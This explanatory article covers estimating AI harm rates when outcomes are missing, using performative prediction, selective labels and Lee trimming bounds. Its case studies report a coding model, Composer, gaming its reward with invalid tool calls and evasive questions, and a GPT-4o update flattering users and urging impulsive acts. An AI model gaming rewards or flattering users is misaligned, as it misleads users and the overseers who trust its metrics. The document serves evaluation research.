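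Using only the logs worked surprisingly well for picking a model, probably because a biased score can still pick the right one if the bias affects all models about equally. But such a score doesn't help a developer who needs the harm rate itself. In estimating each model's average quality, the method with the worst recommendations had the smallest error (0.020), compared with 0.048 for the logs alone and 0.084 for the experiment alone. A doubly robust correction reduced the error for the logs alone but nearly doubled it for the experiment alone, because it added noise from a few randomised cases.

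A second test used software fixes by coding agents. Choosing features from the logs worked best when the score mostly rewarded tidy, focused changes, which those features captured. Methods that learned from the logged outcomes did better once the score gave more than a modest weight to whether the fix worked. The best method therefore depends on what the developer counts as a good outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised test before any real decision.

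Both tests used real outputs, but the researchers resampled them to create the logs and experiments, so they built in the hidden causes themselves. The outcomes were also quality scores, which every reply has, while serious harm is much rarer. At the 0.32% rate that the audit found in the week of traffic, an experiment with 200 conversations would contain no harmful ones about half the time. Researchers would need about 9,400 conversations to expect 30 harmful ones.

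## When the system changes its own users and training data

In a replay, the new model answers messages that people wrote to the old one. After a release, the new model's answers influence who keeps using the product, what those people ask next, and which outcomes the developer has recorded when it trains the next model. Each round of training starts from data that the previous round has filtered, so a small bias can grow.

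A harm rate can fall even though the model hasn't changed. Suppose a health assistant has 100,000 users, of whom 10,000 are seriously ill. Each month its advice harms 5% of the ill users and 0.5% of the others, a rate of 0.95% overall. If 20% of the ill users and 5% of the others leave each month, and nobody joins, the rate falls steadily to 0.67% after six months, which could be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

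Retraining can then add to the damage. Ill people have fallen from 10% of users to about 4%, so recent conversations contain fewer of the questions that led to the most harm. If a model trained on these conversations answers those questions worse, more ill users will leave.

### Predictions that change what happens

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and three co-authors published a general theory of *performative prediction*, in which using a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and higher interest makes loans harder to repay. Suppose also that the actual default rate is 5% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank predicts 6%, 8% of borrowers default. It then updates its prediction to 8%, and 9% default. With further updates the predictions approach 10%, where the predicted and actual rates are equal.

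That is a *stable point*, meaning a model that best fits the data its own use produces, so retraining produces the same model. A stable point isn't necessarily a good outcome. If the bank had charged interest as though only 2% of borrowers would default, only 6% would have defaulted.

Retraining reaches the stable point here because each round halves the remaining distance. If a one-point rise in the prediction raised defaults by more than one point, each round would move the prediction further from the stable point. Perdomo and his co-authors proved a general version of this result, but they assumed that the decision-maker sees every outcome.

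Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, drop that assumption. In a lending example, each round has five steps:

1. The lender publishes a model.
2. People respond to it, which may change their finances and their chance of repaying.
3. The lender sees the recorded features of every applicant.
4. It scores the applicants and accepts those at or above a threshold.
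5. It finds out whether the accepted applicants repay, and learns nothing about the rest.

The lender then retrains and starts again. A developer that retrains a guard on delivered conversations goes through the same cycle.

### How retraining can lock in a mistake

Valdrighi and colleagues give an example in which this goes badly wrong even though nobody responds to the model. Every applicant would repay a loan. A tenth of them have a high score (x = 1) and the rest have a low one (x = −1). The model estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and θ is a number between 0 and some maximum B. The lender accepts anyone with an estimated chance of at least 50%.

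If the lender knew every outcome, the best choice would be θ = 0. The model would then give everyone a 50% chance and the lender would accept them all. (The estimate is too low, but raising θ would make it even lower for the 90% with low scores.)

Suppose instead that the lender starts with θ slightly above zero and retrains only on accepted cases. It accepts only people with high scores, all of them repay, and retraining moves θ to B. With B = 5, the model gives high scorers a 99.3% chance of repaying and low scorers a 0.7% chance. The lender keeps rejecting 90% of applicants, and every loan it makes seems to confirm the model.

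The example is deliberately extreme, since this model cannot represent everyone repaying. A more flexible model might do better, but the lender's records would still contain no evidence about people with low scores.

To correct for this, Valdrighi and colleagues use the real outcomes of accepted cases and assume nearly the worst about rejected ones. Let ℓ(x, y, θ) be the penalty for the model's prediction when the outcome is y, and let Δ be the penalty when y = 1 minus the penalty when y = 0. If the chance that y = 1 is somewhere between l and u, the penalty for a rejected case is

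ℓ(x, 0, θ) + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

The logarithm is smooth and always slightly larger than both lΔ and uΔ, so the formula never understates the expected penalty. The lender retrains by minimizing the average penalty over all cases.

The limits l and u come from similar cases with known outcomes. Suppose 10% of the conversations just below a guard's threshold are harmful, and the harm rate changes by at most 2 percentage points for every 0.1 difference in classifier score. Blocked conversations that score 0.2 above the threshold then have a harm rate between 6% and 14%.

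This correction keeps the model within a limited distance of the stable point, although Valdrighi and colleagues don't prove that the model converges. Suppose that retraining with every outcome known would multiply the distance to the stable point by η each round, and that the missing outcomes move each retrained model by at most κ. The distance then eventually falls to κ/(1 − η) or less. With η = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, this bound is 0.2.

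The guarantee has demanding assumptions. People must respond only mildly to changes in the model, but a sharp threshold can make their response too strong. The penalty must be strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), which is generally not true for large neural networks. The lender must also know how quickly outcomes can change between similar cases, which it can't learn from accepted cases alone.

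A simulation based on real credit scores ran for 400 rounds, with 100,000 applicants in each. The corrected method came closer to the stable point than any other method that lacked the rejected applicants' outcomes. Keeping data from the three latest rounds barely improved on ordinary retraining with only accepted applicants. A doubly robust method diverged, probably because the threshold gave some applicants no chance of acceptance.

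The researchers gave their method the true limit on how quickly outcomes change, 0.15. When they instead estimated the limit from 2,000 randomly accepted applicants, they got 0.287. Using this estimate increased the distance to the stable point from 0.212 to 0.363 but hardly changed the prediction error. A developer without an expert who can supply such a limit would therefore still have to accept some cases at random to estimate it.

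### A coding model trained on its users' reactions

The company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways missing outcomes distorted this training.

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a garbled command to read a file. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point and a discarded attempt counts as zero. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.4 points on average, so an invalid call scores better. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

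Part of the reward also depended on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer could avoid a penalty by asking a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, so it began asking more questions and editing less. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward. The share of edits that users keep wouldn't have revealed this problem, because it can rise when a model avoids difficult edits. A developer also has to track how many edits the model attempts.

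### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an April update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update changed several things, including memory and the freshness of the data, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal.

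Before the release, tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Their ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how they used the product suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

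The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) add that people who tried the new version were more likely to come back each day. They also report that OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI therefore had no direct measure of these harms to compare with the good ratings.

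### What went wrong with the ratings

Selection could have skewed the ratings in two ways. Users who enjoy flattery may be more willing to rate than users who find it irritating, and irritated users may leave and stop rating. OpenAI's account has no figures on who rated or who left, so outsiders can't tell how much either effect distorted the ratings. The complaints after the release don't show this either, since they came from the most vocal users.

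Approval can be a poor substitute for measuring harm even when everyone gives a rating. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with either a sycophantic AI model or a non-sycophantic one. People who got the sycophantic model rated its responses 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. All the participants answered the same questions, so differences in who chose to give a rating can't explain the result. However, the result relies on what people said they would do after one conversation about a fairly minor conflict.

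OpenAI also used the same kind of user feedback to train the model and to evaluate it. Training on ratings raises a model's ratings, but it can do so by making the model more helpful or more flattering. A high approval rate in an A/B test then shows that the training worked, but not which of these changes occurred. Counting flattering replies in a random sample would have helped to distinguish them.

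OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much each problem contributed. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says that several changes, each of which looked beneficial alone, may together have weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thinks the ratings probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion, that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

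OpenAI could test these explanations by training one version without the ratings and another with ratings weighted to represent all users. People would then grade a random sample of replies from each. If the weighted version flattered people as much as the original update did, selection was probably not the main cause. This result seems likely, because people in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues approved of sycophantic replies even without selective rating.

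### When two models keep different users

In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. But a developer that measures long-term satisfaction inside its product collects data only from users who stay.

A system's effect on who keeps using it can bias even a randomised comparison. Suppose a developer randomly assigns 10,000 users to model A and 10,000 to model B. Three months later, 9,000 still use A and 8,000 still use B. The harm rate is 2% among A's remaining users and 2.4% among B's. A's lower rate may arise because the two groups no longer contain the same kinds of people, rather than because A is safer.

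Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed *trimming bounds* for such cases. They compare the models only for people who would stay with either one. The key assumption is that nobody would stay with B but leave A. Since the developer assigned users at random, each group of 10,000 should then contain about the same mix:

| Type of user | Number | Still there with A | Still there with B |
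|---|---|---|---|
| Would stay with either model | 8,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Would stay only with A | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| Would stay only with B | 0 (assumed) | No | Yes |
| Would leave either model | 1,000 | No | No |

B's remaining users all belong to the 8,000 who would stay with either model, so their harm rate of 2.4% needs no adjustment. A's remaining users include 1,000 extra people, which is 11.1% of the 9,000:

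share to trim = (0.90 − 0.80) / 0.90 = 11.1%

The developer can't tell which people these are, but it can work out the extremes. A harmed 180 of its remaining users. If all 180 were among the extra 1,000, A's harm rate among people who would stay with either model is zero. If none were, it is 180 out of 8,000, or 2.25%. In general, with a harm rate h and a trimmed share p, the bounds are

max{0, (h − p) / (1 − p)} ≤ harm rate ≤ min{1, h / (1 − p)}

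In this example, A is safer by 0.15 to 2.4 percentage points for the people who would stay with either model, before allowing for sampling error. If B's rate had been 1.5%, either model could have been safer.

The width of the bounds depends on the difference in retention between the groups, not on how many people left. Lee studied Job Corps, a US training program for disadvantaged young people, where wages were recorded only for people with jobs. Ninety weeks after people joined the study, about 54% had no recorded wage. But almost the same share of each group was working, so the bounds on the program's effect on wages ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

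For rare harms, even a small difference in retention can make the bounds wide relative to the harm rate. The lower bound is zero whenever the trimmed share is at least as large as the harm rate. If A had kept 8,100 users instead of 9,000, with the same 2% harm rate, its bounds would have been about 0.8% to 2.0%.

Recorded user features can also narrow the bounds, as *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) explains. Suppose each model keeps 4,000 health users, and A's extra 1,000 people all use it for coding. Of the 180 people A harmed, 160 are health users and 20 are coders. The developer then needs to trim only coders, which removes at most 20 harmed users. This raises the lower bound on A's harm rate from 0% to 2.0%, while the upper bound stays at 2.25%.

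### If some users would stay only with B

The data can't confirm that nobody would stay only with B, and the assumption is doubtful when two models have different personalities. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked the one they most wanted to continue with. Just over half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic one, and the rest picked one of the others. A sycophantic model could therefore keep more users overall but lose some who would have stayed with a less sycophantic one.

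Even a small violation of the assumption can make the bounds exclude the true effect. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which only 2.5% of people violate it, and the bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46 although the true effect is zero. Equal retention doesn't rule out a violation, because two models can each keep 80% of users but keep different people. A developer can check for this by comparing the recorded features of the users who remain under each model.

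Lee also describes a fallback, from Zhang and Rubin, that works without the assumption if the two retention rates total more than 100%. Since 10% of users leave A and 20% leave B, at least 70% would stay with either model. As many as 2,000 of A's 9,000 remaining users (22.2%) might be people who would have left B. Among the people who would stay with either model, A's harm rate is between 0% and 2.57% and B's is between 0% and 2.74%. These ranges overlap, so the developer can no longer tell which model is safer.

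Trimming bounds also leave out anyone who would leave one or both models, including people who leave because they came to harm.

### Measurements that the system can't influence

The most direct solution is a fixed panel of users whom the developer keeps contacting after they leave. The developer should recruit them at random before assigning them to a model, and contact everyone on the same schedule. The Job Corps study did this, interviewing people 12, 30 and 48 months after they entered it. Suppose the developer reaches a random 500 of the 1,000 people who left model A and finds that 30 came to harm. That implies about 60 among all 1,000, and a harm rate of 2.4% among everyone who started with A. Without the interviews, the developer would have known only that the rate was between 1.8% and 11.8%. The developer also needs to recruit new panels regularly, because people who join later may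 use the product differently.

A random audit can show how harm changes among current users if the developer keeps the audited conversations out of training. A model trained on those conversations may do well when tested on them without improving on others. A developer that also wants randomly chosen cases for training can split them at random in advance, using one part to train and the other to measure harm.

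A lasting comparison group helps separate the model's effects from changes in the world. The Job Corps study kept 5,977 applicants out of the program for three years. An AI developer could similarly keep a small random share of users on an old model. If harm rises from 0.30% to 0.50% with the new model and from 0.30% to 0.45% with the old one, the new model accounts for only 0.05 percentage points of the increase. The developer should count everyone in their original group, including people who leave. Users in the comparison group miss improvements, but the developer should still give them urgent safety fixes.

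Testing a new model against only the previous version can miss a problem that builds up over several updates, so the comparison should include a model old enough to reveal gradual changes. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored was among those that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had already called too sycophantic.

Finally, the developer needs at least one measure of harm that it never uses as a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward when training GPT-5. In early A/B tests, sycophancy in a random sample of responses was 69% lower than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% lower for paid users. But OpenAI doesn't specify whether the same grader supplied the reward and measured the improvement. If it did, some of the drop could come from GPT-5 flattering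 users in ways the grader doesn't recognize.

A harm estimate can also become misleading when it is used to choose between models. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true harm rate of 0.30%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. The lowest estimate will typically be about 0.21%. Measuring the chosen model again on new conversations removes this error, but still misses any harm that the grader consistently overlooks. To find that harm, the developer needs a different source of evidence, such as human reviewers or interviews with the panel.
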